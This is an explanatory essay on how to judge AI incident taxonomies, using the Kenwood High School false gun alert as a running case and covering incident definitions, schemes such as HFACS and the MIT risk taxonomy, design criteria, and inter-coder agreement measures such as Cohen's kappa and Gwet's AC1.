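# How to Judge an AI Incident Taxonomy: Reliability, Coverage and Predictive Use

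## What incident taxonomies are and what they are used for

An incident taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for applying them, for sorting events that caused or nearly caused harm. It lets safety staff count, compare and search large numbers of incident reports. A coder reads each report and picks the categories. For AI incidents, the coder is sometimes a language model.

The closest precedent for an AI incident taxonomy is the list of causes of death. William Farr, the first medical statistician at the General Register Office of England and Wales, complained that doctors had three or four names for each disease and used each name for as many different diseases. In 1853 the International Statistical Congress asked Farr and a colleague to draw up a uniform list, which grew into today's International Classification of Diseases. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*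 (Sherman, Castro and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar problem with medical errors 150 years later, when there were many local schemes and no way to add up their results. AI incidents are now also classified under many separate schemes whose results can't be added up.

### One incident, several labels

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software, which scans school camera footage for objects that look like firearms, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives the sequence of events. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed the images and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert anyway to the school's assigned police officer, who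 called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns and handcuffed Allen, then found that he had a bag of crisps, not a gun.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms and near-harms, lists the case as *Incident 1250*. Its labels come from a taxonomy developed by MIT researchers. They give the main cause as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", the timing as "post-deployment", and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and labels news reports. Its entry, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), lists the same incident under two types of harm, "psychological" and "human or fundamental rights".

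The two sets of labels are compatible, since the AIID's mostly describe what went wrong and the OECD's describe the harm Allen suffered. Somebody looking for unreliable detectors would want the AIID labels, while the OECD's would suit work on children's rights.

Neither set includes the principal. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported a longer list of findings from an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the crisp packet. Anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, and staff had had no individual training on the system. Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) quotes Omnilert as saying that "the process functioned as intended". Each of the inspector general's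 findings is a causal factor, meaning a single condition or act said to have contributed to an incident. A taxonomy that records only one main cause has to drop the others, and people disagree about which one to keep.

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and threats

Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD's definition requires that harm has actually occurred. It covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AIID's definition is looser, covering "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment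 in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm can be merely alleged, the AIID's editors can file a case before anyone has established the facts.

Without the principal's call, the event would have been only a false alert that staff cancelled two minutes later. An editor could still have filed it as a near harm under the AIID's wording, but it would not have been an incident under the OECD's. The OECD monitor has a separate label, "hazard", for events where the harm is only potential.

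A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by luck or because someone intervened. Healthcare has struggled for years to decide what counts as one. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* criticises the World Health Organization's scheme because its users cannot distinguish cases where a timely intervention prevented harm from cases that never carried any risk. The cancelled alert would belong in the first group, and a safety team would want to know that because it is evidence that the check worked.

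"Hazard" also has a broader sense than the OECD's. In hospitals it covers any threat to safety, and *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* gives unsafe equipment and misleading labels as examples. In that sense, the phone display at Kenwood was a hazard for as long as staff had been using it, and on 20 October it also became a causal factor. "Threat" is broader still and covers anything that could go wrong, or that somebody could do on purpose, whether or not it has ever happened. A list of threats can therefore include an AI system that helps to build a biological weapon, even if no such case has been recorded.

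Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause, some by harm, and others by severity alone. One that sorts by severity is the American index for medication errors, which *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents* applies to emergency care of children. In this index, A and B cover risks that never reached the patient, C and D cover events that reached the patient but did no harm, and E to I cover increasing harm, from temporary harm at E to a contribution to the patient's death at I. The letters indicate how severe an event was but not why it happened. Threat taxonomies start from what people fear or foresee, so they can be written without records of real events.

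### The schemes that recur

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of aviation accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, based it on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when several layers of defence have holes. The last hole is usually something an operator did, but others may have existed for weeks at higher levels of the organisation. Reason didn't specify what the holes were in day-to-day operations, so Shappell and Wiegmann identified them by analysing more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. They then refined the list with data from other military and civilian organisations, ending with 17 categories on four levels.

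| Level | Categories | Where the Kenwood findings might fall (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors: skill-based, decision, perceptual. Violations: routine, exceptional | The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource mismanagement (poor coordination); personal readiness | The principal did not know that the security office had cleared the alert |
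| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | Staff had no individual training |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process | Alerts went to fifteen people; the phone display could hide a cancellation |

Even in this short exercise, some classifications are unclear. Missing a message is a lapse of attention, which HFACS puts under skill-based errors. Calling the school's police officer instead of the central security office is a wrong procedure, and so a decision error. A coder who treats the principal's conduct as one act has to choose between the two categories. The phone display fits best under resource management, which covers badly designed equipment, but Shappell and Wiegmann wrote that category with budgets and the purchase of aircraft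 in mind.

The International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS) is the World Health Organization's (WHO's) scheme for healthcare, and it covers much more than causes. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) has ten classes: incident type, patient outcomes, patient characteristics, incident characteristics, contributing factors or hazards, organisational outcomes, detection, mitigating factors, ameliorating actions, and actions taken to reduce risk. These contain some 600 narrower concepts, and WHO calls the result "not yet a complete classification".

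One of WHO's examples shows that the incident type, the central class, can change with the outcome. A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, gets up at night, slips and falls. If the patient is unharmed, the incident type is "patient accident - fall". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the type probably becomes "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. A hospital that counted falls by incident type would then omit the most serious ones.

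The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a taxonomy that sorts AI incidents by the harm done. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set it out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents. They mainly distinguish tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income, a damaged car), from intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly (distress, a violation of rights, damage to a reputation). They separate the two because people agree more readily about tangible harm. They also distinguish a harm event, where harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, where it reasonably could have. They define a near miss as a harm issue in which the harm was imminent.

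Hoffmann and Frase also count an incident only if a clear chain of events links the AI's behaviour to the harm and the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. Kenwood easily meets the second condition, since without an alert the principal would have had nothing to report. A coder has to decide whether the chain is still clear after three officials had reviewed and cancelled the alert. Nearly all the harm at Kenwood was also intangible, the kind on which Hoffmann and Frase expect disagreement.

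**GMF.** The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies the technical causes of AI incidents. Outsiders rarely know why an AI system failed, so Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, have the coder infer causes from what is known. The news report nearly always gives the system's goal, such as face recognition. The coder finds earlier incidents with the same goal, looks at the methods those systems used, and combines this with expert knowledge to infer the likely method. From the goal and method, the coder then infers likely failure causes, such as "distributional bias". Every label is tagged "known" or "potential". Across the first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential", and an incident had on average 3.8 failure causes and 1.2 goals. The tags make the uncertainty visible, but much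 of what GMF records about causes is still informed guesswork. This version also covers only technical failure causes, so it would again leave out the principal and the phone display.

The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers descriptions of AI risks from published documents and sorts them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity presented as the main cause (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, ranging from discrimination and toxicity to AI system safety. The AIID's page, *MIT*, divides these into 23 subdomains, while the version that Sidhu and colleagues describe has 24. The domain taxonomy was designed for risks, so it is a threat taxonomy that others now apply to incidents, and some of its subdomains, such as AI welfare, concern events that may never have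 occurred. Sidhu and colleagues class it as a harm taxonomy. That description fits "discrimination" better than "lack of capability or robustness", the Kenwood label, which describes a fault in a machine. Software assigned the MIT labels in the AIID.

The AIID's *List of taxonomies* shows the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side, and none of them covers the whole database. Healthcare researchers also use more than one taxonomy. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a case report from a heart intensive care unit, classified a single failure separately with five frameworks, including ICPS and a hospital version of HFACS, because each captured a different aspect of it. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety does little harm, because taxonomies that answer different questions can coexist. Conflicting definitions of an incident do cause friction, in their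 view, because legal obligations depend on them.

### What each use requires

A taxonomy that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

The most modest use is finding similar cases. In November 2025 another Omnilert false alarm, at Parkville High School, led staff to move students, and the AIID's editors linked that record to Kenwood by hand. The site's automatic text matching also lists a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall as similar to Kenwood. Useful categories would bring up Parkville and leave out the robot. This quality is called discrimination, meaning how well the categories separate events that differ in ways that matter. On the AIID's MIT page, 253 of 988 classified incidents share Kenwood's subdomain, which leaves a searcher a lot of reading. The timing field discriminates even less, with 958 of the 988 marked "post-deployment", as one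 would expect because AI systems seldom hurt anyone before they are deployed.

Tracking trends requires reliability, which is how far different coders, or one coder on two occasions, give the same incident the same category. If the number of incidents involving physical harm doubles, a ministry will want to know that the coders did not simply change their habits. The OECD's monitor shows how classifications can vary, because its software wrote a separate justification for every news article about Kenwood. For one article it recorded harm to Allen's "physical and psychological well-being", and for another it wrote that the harm was "not physical injury". The articles differed, so this is not a fair test of the software, but whether Kenwood was counted as a physical harm would depend on which article was used. The proper test is a coding trial, in which several coders independently classify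 the same incidents and researchers compare their answers.

Trends also depend on record coverage, the share of events in the world that reach the database. Baltimore County staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and by the inspector general's count fewer than 1 percent warranted a police response. Matthews (2026) points out in *What is Omnilalert?* that some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects worth a second look, so it is unclear how many were plain mistakes. Kenwood drew press coverage because the police came. Hoffmann and Frase found that incidents rose steeply in both the AIID and a rival collection, but that the totals differed substantially, which they attributed to different definitions and collection methods. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more harm or more press coverage.

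Category coverage is the share of relevant events that fit a category other than "other". It can fall over time. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Making the categories vaguer can raise coverage, but it also makes them worse at distinguishing between incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy can be exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

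Choosing preventive measures is the most demanding use of a taxonomy because it requires labels to be valid, meaning true, and agreement between coders does not establish validity. Two coders who read only the three news stories in the AIID's file on Kenwood might both pick "AI" as the main cause and recommend a better detector. The inspector general, who had access to the people involved, recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. Coders of AI incidents seldom have such an investigation to check their labels against. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, extent or severity of harm is unavoidable in incident reporting.

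A true label may not be helpful. "Post-deployment" is true of Kenwood, for example, but would not help prevent anything. Predictive use means using category counts or patterns to predict later incidents or to choose what to prevent. Shappell and Wiegmann intended HFACS to be used this way, to find the kinds of error that recur, aim a safety programme at them, and then check whether those errors become rarer. Testing whether a taxonomy works for this purpose requires data on later accidents, which a coding trial cannot supply.

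The last use is legal. Some laws require companies to report certain AI incidents, within a day or two in the most urgent cases. Different people, working to a deadline with little information, must agree on whether an event is reportable, and fine categories matter little for this. Definitions based on harm work better here than definitions based on cause, because harm can be established sooner. What had happened to Allen was clear by the morning after the police came to Kenwood, but the inspector general's account of why it happened took until the following month.

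## Criteria that can be checked without data

Readers can find some faults in a taxonomy before anyone uses it to code incidents. An early set of criteria for doing this comes from computer security. In the 1990s, security teams each had their own terms for attacks, so they could not combine their figures. Howard and Longstaff (1998) proposed a shared vocabulary in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, and took six criteria for judging it from the security writer Edward Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive (no incident fits two), exhaustive (every incident fits one), unambiguous, repeatable (different people reach the same classification), accepted (intuitive enough for general use) and useful (giving some insight into the field).

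Howard and Longstaff then reviewed the existing schemes. One popular format was a plain list of terms. For example, one list of 24 kinds of attack included both "viruses and worms" and "logic bombs", which are pieces of hidden code triggered by a date or event. These categories overlap because a virus can contain a logic bomb. A single counterexample is enough to show the overlap, even if it is hypothetical.

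Showing without data that a taxonomy meets the criteria is much harder than showing that it fails them. Howard and Longstaff could argue that a scheme would not be repeatable because experts disagreed about what a computer virus was. Agreement on the definition would not have proved the scheme repeatable, because people who accept the same definition may still apply it differently. Howard and Longstaff also conceded that any taxonomy only approximates reality and should be expected to fall short in some respects.

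### Nickerson's ending conditions

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) wrote *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* to make taxonomy building less haphazard. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and judged that in 24 of them the authors had simply chosen categories that made sense to them.

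"A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems" defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The MIT causal taxonomy has this form, with its three fields as the dimensions.

The builder first decides what the taxonomy is for, and every category must follow from that purpose. For example, a taxonomy of computers would have categories for memory and processors if it were for buyers who want processing power, or for the interface if it were for people who care about everyday use. The builder then works in rounds, in some grouping real objects by what they have in common, and in others proposing categories from theory and looking for objects that fit them. The rounds stop when the taxonomy meets a set of "ending conditions".

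Eight of these are objective. The builder must have examined all the objects or a representative sample. The last round must not have merged or split any objects, added any dimensions or characteristics, or merged or split any of those. Every characteristic needs at least one object. Finally, no dimension, characteristic or combination of characteristics may duplicate another. The other five are subjective:

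- **Concise:** there are few enough dimensions to keep in mind, perhaps five to nine.
- **Robust:** the categories separate the objects well enough to be of interest, which is another name for discrimination.
- **Comprehensive:** every known object has a place, and no important dimension is missing.
- **Extendible:** a later user can easily add a dimension or characteristic.
- **Explanatory:** an object's place in the taxonomy helps a reader to understand it.

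Nickerson and colleagues would also drop any characteristic that has the same value for nearly all objects. The MIT timing field, which is "post-deployment" for almost every AIID incident, comes close to failing this test.

They called the five subjective conditions necessary but not sufficient for a useful taxonomy. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that others use the taxonomy, which they admitted was circular. Supporters of HFACS have similarly cited its adoption by the US Navy and Army as evidence that it is usable. But organisations can adopt a scheme before anyone has tested it. The whole US Department of Defense agreed in 2005 to use an expanded HFACS, and *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O’Connor, 2008) presented the first attempt to evaluate the expanded version.

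### What HFACS's authors and the AIID ask for

In *Human Error Perspectives in Aviation* (2001), Wiegmann and Shappell complained that safety staff had no clearly defined way to choose between the many frameworks for human error. The questions they asked about their own framework, HFACS, in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001) were more demanding than Nickerson's. They asked whether it could accommodate every human cause in the civil accident records, whether different users would agree on the coding, and whether recoding the accidents would reveal any previously unknown safety problems. All three require accident records, and the last is the hardest to satisfy, because a taxonomy can be tidy and reliable without revealing a new problem.

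The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) governs which new taxonomies the database will host. Its seven principles cover relevance, scientific rigour, practicality, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and technical format. Some of these are easy to verify, such as whether a taxonomy comes in a machine-readable format with a unique identifier for each category.

The requirements for the categories are looser. Definitions should be "clear enough to resolve classification disputes", and the number of categories should be reasonable. The policy strongly favors peer review or academic validation, and it also favors taxonomies already applied to all the relevant incidents. It does not specify a test or threshold for agreement between coders, so a proposer can satisfy it without showing that two people gave the same incident the same label. Peer reviewers who only read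 the definitions can't tell whether they settle disputes, because that depends on how coders apply them.

### A taxonomy that grades itself

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, shows how much can be checked without data. Its taxonomy classifies people who might misuse an AI model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would use it before releasing a model to state which kind of attacker their safety tests assume. The taxonomy has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in total, which gives 12,500 possible profiles.

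Zhang built a taxonomy using Nickerson's method, then graded it against the method's thirteen ending conditions and found that it met them all. Nickerson and colleagues wrote those conditions to tell a builder when to stop, and treated evaluation of the finished taxonomy as a separate step. Still, Zhang reports the grades, so a reader can ask how many of them someone else could confirm.

| Condition | Zhang's verdict | What an outsider can do |
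|---|---|---|
| Representative sample examined | A "full review" of the threat literature | Check the sources. Zhang elsewhere calls it a "targeted review" and names four main works, which are writings about attackers and not a sample of attackers |
| Nothing added, merged or split in the last round (three conditions) | The final round needed no changes | Take Zhang's word for it |
| Every tier has a member | Each has a "plausible" type of actor | Check the examples. Real cases support the spending tiers, but the top organisational tier has no parallel in the terrorism research that Zhang used |
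| No duplicate attributes | Each is "conceptually distinct" | Argue the point |
| No duplicate tiers | The tiers do not overlap | Check the definitions, some of which do overlap |
| No duplicate combinations | The grid guarantees it | Confirm it only if the tiers do not overlap |
| Concise | Six attributes | Count them |
| Robust; explanatory | The attributes capture how attackers differ | Agree or disagree |
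| Comprehensive | It covers every attacker described in companies' safety policies | Check, by coding those policies |
| Extendible | Users can add rows and tiers | Confirm it, as for almost any grid |

The overlap is in organisational capacity. A "siloed" actor is one person or a cluster of up to four, a "group" has roughly four to twelve members, a "specialized" organisation twelve to thirty, and a "structured" one thirty to a hundred. A crew of twelve fits two tiers. This is a small slip, and a coder could avoid it by ignoring the headcounts, because the tiers also differ in structure (a specialized organisation has defined roles, for instance). If the coder uses both criteria, they can conflict. A crew of twenty without defined roles is specialized by size but not by structure, so the coder needs a rule for which criterion comes first.

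A more serious problem is that three of the twelve codes in Zhang's two worked examples seem to contradict the definitions, even though Zhang was coding imaginary people whose every detail was known. The first example is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI "beyond the basic consumer interfaces". That matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, for people who type prompts into existing products, but Zhang assigns the second, for people who run their own models. The second example is a small criminal gang with "intermediate" AI skills. "Intermediate" is the name of the second tier, but Zhang assigns the third. The gang also rents its infrastructure, but Zhang gives it the code for actors who own and control theirs.

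A reader who has the definitions can find these mismatches in a few minutes. Checking against Nickerson's thirteen conditions would not have revealed them, because none of the conditions requires a second person to classify anything.

### Where the criteria conflict

The easiest way to make categories exclusive and exhaustive is to have very few of them. Howard and Longstaff discuss a scheme that sorts attacks by result into corruption of information, leakage of information and denial of service. Most attacks fit just one of the three, but they found that so few categories gave little insight. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge the same tension between conciseness and robustness, and leave the right balance to future research. The AIID policy doesn't specify the balance either. Under it, categories should be neither so fine that they are unwieldy nor so few that their use is limited.

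Critics said that the categories in HFACS were too coarse to identify specific operational problems or suggest remedies, so the Department of Defense version added a layer of 147 detailed codes. This version has separate codes for overconfidence and complacency, for example, and a pilot who skips a safety check might plausibly get either. After trying it on naval aviators, O'Connor concluded that it needed fewer codes with less overlap.

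Adding an "other" category makes any taxonomy exhaustive, but only in form. Howard and Longstaff took the "other" categories in one scheme for security flaws as a sign that its list might be incomplete. This reading is more useful, because the builder can count the incidents in "other" to see how much the named categories miss.

Detailed categories also go out of date. Nickerson and colleagues built a sample taxonomy of mobile phone applications and deliberately left out device type and network speed, since categories based on them might soon be obsolete. They sorted applications by how people interact with them, for example whether information flows one way or both. Howard and Longstaff described their 1998 list of attackers' tools as "currently" exhaustive. It includes "autonomous agent", which then meant a self-running program such as a worm. A coder today could easily file an attack by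 an AI agent there. The list would still be exhaustive, but a chart of the category's growth since 1998 would combine two very different kinds of attack. Renaming or splitting the category would fix that but break the time series. Sidhu and colleagues list this dilemma among the open problems for AI incidents.

Nickerson's rule against empty categories can also do harm. When Wiegmann and Shappell applied HFACS to 119 commercial airline accidents, they found no cases of poor organisational climate or of crew who had made themselves unfit to fly, for example by ignoring rest rules. Under the rule, they would have had to find examples or delete both categories. They thought HFACS might need simplifying for airlines, but they also suggested that these factors might be common and that investigators rarely identified them. If so, deleting the categories would hide a weakness in the investigations.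 Similarly, if journalists seldom hear about a type of AI incident, deleting its empty category would hide a gap in the reporting.

The AIID's neutrality principle is in tension with the study of causes. Under it, categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". But HFACS includes the categories "inadequate supervision" and "violations", and much of its value comes from recording that managers contributed to an accident. A strict reading of the principle would exclude such a scheme.

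### Several labels for one incident

Real incidents often fit more than one category. Howard and Longstaff observed that attackers generally use several methods, and thought it difficult, if not impossible, to avoid classifying a whole attack in several places. They therefore divided an attack into five parts: the tool, the vulnerability it exploits, the action, its target and the unauthorised result. The coder labels each part from a separate list, so an attack can have five labels but only one correct label from each list.

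HFACS coders similarly classify causal factors instead of accidents. In the airline study, the official investigators had already listed the factors, and the coders added none. AI incidents seldom come with such a list, so someone first has to decide where one factor ends and the next begins, as with the principal's conduct at Kenwood. Coders who split an incident differently will disagree before they choose any categories.

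The AIID goes further and allows several complete taxonomies. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, argued that the database should not offer a single official truth, because people have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. This argument is persuasive for taxonomies that answer different questions, but less so when two coders using the same taxonomy disagree about a fact. One of them may be wrong, and hosting both answers does not help a user find out which.

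Multiple labels also make counts harder to compare. In the airline study, 60.5 percent of accidents involved a skill-based error, 28.6 percent a decision error, 26.9 percent a violation and 14.3 percent a perceptual error. These add up to 130 percent, which is fine within one study, but a team that looked harder for contributing causes in the same accidents would report higher figures in every category. Neither team's figures can be compared with those from a database that allows one label per incident.

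Teams that respond to computer security incidents have a partial remedy in Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which explicitly allows an incident to have more than one classification. It strongly advises teams to use only the main categories when they exchange data and to keep the finer ones for internal use, because sharing those would cause confusion. The AIID policy says only that a new taxonomy should "ideally" be mappable to the other major ones. Such a mapping is feasible between two lists of harms, but not between a list of faults and a list of harms, like the two applied to Kenwood.

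## How agreement between coders is measured

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of incidents that two coders put in the same category. But coders can agree often without telling any incidents apart. In the MIT timing field, for example, about 97 percent of the classified AIID incidents are "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned timing labels at random in that proportion, without reading the reports, would still agree about 94 percent of the time.

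Comparing totals is worse, because two coders who each blame poor training for 20 of 100 incidents will have matching totals even if they picked entirely different incidents. In *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, Ross and Plunkett (2004) describe coders classifying root causes whose overall coding patterns had a correlation of 0.837, but who agreed on only 42 percent of individual cases.

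Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It measures how far two coders get beyond the agreement that chance would give them:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement for each category is the share of incidents that one coder puts there times the share that the other coder puts there, and the total expected agreement is the sum over all categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

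### Why rare categories lower kappa

Suppose coders A and B read two sets of 100 incidents, one with many injuries and one with few, and decide whether each incident caused a physical injury.

| | Both choose "injury" | Only A does | Only B does | Both choose "no injury" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many injuries | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Few injuries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |

Agreement is 90 percent in both sets. Where injuries are common, each coder uses each label half the time, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Where injuries are rare, each coder chooses "no injury" 90 times and "injury" 10 times, so the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

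The coders disagree ten times in each set. But when one label is so common, chance alone would produce 82 points of agreement. That leaves only 18 points of possible agreement beyond chance, and the ten disagreements remove more than half of them.

The lower kappa reflects a real disagreement about injuries. At least one coder saw an injury in 15 of the incidents, but they agreed on only 5 of those. A's list of injuries would contain ten incidents, and B would reject half of them. Nearly all of the 90 percent agreement comes from incidents where neither coder saw an injury. The rare categories in a safety database are often the ones people most want to find, so readers need an agreement figure for each category, not just one for the whole taxonomy.

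Kappa can rise even when the coders differ more in how often they record an injury. Suppose the ten disagreements in the second set all go the same way, so that A finds 5 injuries and B finds those 5 plus 10 more. Kappa then rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes both effects as known "paradoxes" of kappa.

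### Severity scales, more coders and missing labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a list of causes, but on a severity scale, confusing no harm with temporary harm is a smaller error than confusing no harm with permanent harm. Weighted kappa, which Banerjee (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, traces to a 1968 paper by Cohen, counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

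Two coders might rate 100 incidents on that three-step scale, each using the lowest step 40 times, the middle step 20 times and the highest step 40 times. If they disagree on 20 incidents, ordinary kappa is 0.69, whether their ratings differ by one step or two. With a weight of 1 for a one-step gap and 2 for a two-step gap, weighted kappa is 0.79 if all the disagreements are one step apart and 0.58 if they are all two steps apart. Squaring the gaps, another common choice, changes these figures to 0.88 and 0.50, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers also report the weights.

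Fleiss' kappa handles more than two coders. For each incident, it takes the share of all possible pairs of coders who agree. If three of five coders choose the same category and the other two disagree with them and with each other, 3 of the 10 pairs agree. The observed agreement is the average of these shares across all incidents. For the expected agreement, researchers pool everyone's labels, square each category's share of them and add up the squares.

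Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It works with any number of coders and with labels that are categories, ranks or numbers. It can also be used when some labels are missing, which is useful when volunteers have each coded only some of the incidents.

Gwet, who wrote the *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, developed the coefficient AC1 to avoid the drop in kappa when one category dominates. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two categories, expected agreement is twice the product of their average shares. For the set with few injuries, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with kappa's expected agreement of 0.82.

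| Measure | Many injuries | Few injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement where at least one coder chose "injury" | 82% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

AC1 is higher for the set in which the coders agreed on only a third of the possible injuries. A paper that reported only AC1 could therefore make very unreliable coding of a rare harm look excellent.

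### Should chance be subtracted at all?

Some safety researchers object to correcting agreement for chance. *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) includes this correction among the problems with how the field measures reliability. The objection is that coders read a report and reason their way to a category, and agreement is their aim, so it makes no sense to attribute part of it to chance. Kappa, which makes this correction, also varies with how common each category is, so it is hard to compare trials that used different incidents.

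Wallace and Ross prefer to report a simple conditional probability, which is how often coder B chose a category when coder A did. In the set with few injuries, this was 50 percent for "injury" and 94 percent for "no injury". Comparing the two figures shows which category is weak, without any assumptions about how often coders would agree by chance.

Ergai defends chance correction by pointing out that coders might agree by guessing, or by following different rules that happen to give the same label. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, argued for kappa on more practical grounds. Dialogue researchers were defending their judgements with several statistics that were hard to interpret or compare, and Carletta wanted them all to use kappa.

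Even if no coder guesses, the expected agreement can serve as a baseline, showing how often the labels would match if they had nothing to do with the incidents. Coders of the timing field may be conscientious, but 94 percent agreement would still be no evidence that they can recognise the rare incident that happened before deployment.

The complaint about comparing trials is harder to answer. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, concluded that even with two categories, choosing properly between the chance-corrected measures requires considering the setting. The practical solution is to publish the full table of which coder chose what, so that anyone can calculate kappa, AC1 or the conditional probabilities without first having to agree on which measure to use.

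### What counts as good agreement

The most widely used labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), who called values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter, accepting data as reliable from 0.80 upwards and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

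These cutoffs are conventions. No theory or experiment shows that data become safe to use at 0.80, and Ergai found few studies to support the Landis and Koch labels. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but below Krippendorff's minimum. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported "acceptable" reliability for HFACS, which Wiegmann and Shappell had created. How reassuring that finding is depends on what counted as acceptable in each paper.

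Kappa also depends on the number of categories and how evenly cases are spread across them. Ergai asked 125 safety professionals to sort 95 short statements into the 19 categories of a later version of HFACS. Pairs of coders agreed 69 percent of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.67, well above the 0.44 in the injury example, where agreement was 90 percent. Ergai had written five statements for each category, so no category was rare and chance agreement was only about 5 percent. Real incidents are not spread evenly across categories, and 69 percent agreement on an uneven set would give a lower kappa.

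### How many incidents a trial needs

Small trials give very uncertain estimates of agreement. With 10 incidents, a single changed label moves percent agreement by 10 points. If two coders agree on 7 of the 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35 to 93 percent, a range that includes both very poor and excellent agreement. If they agree on 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 79 percent.

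Kappa can change even more. Suppose two coders put the same nine incidents in a common category and a tenth in a rare one. They agree completely, so kappa is 1. If one coder moves the tenth incident to the common category, agreement falls only to 90 percent, but kappa drops to 0.

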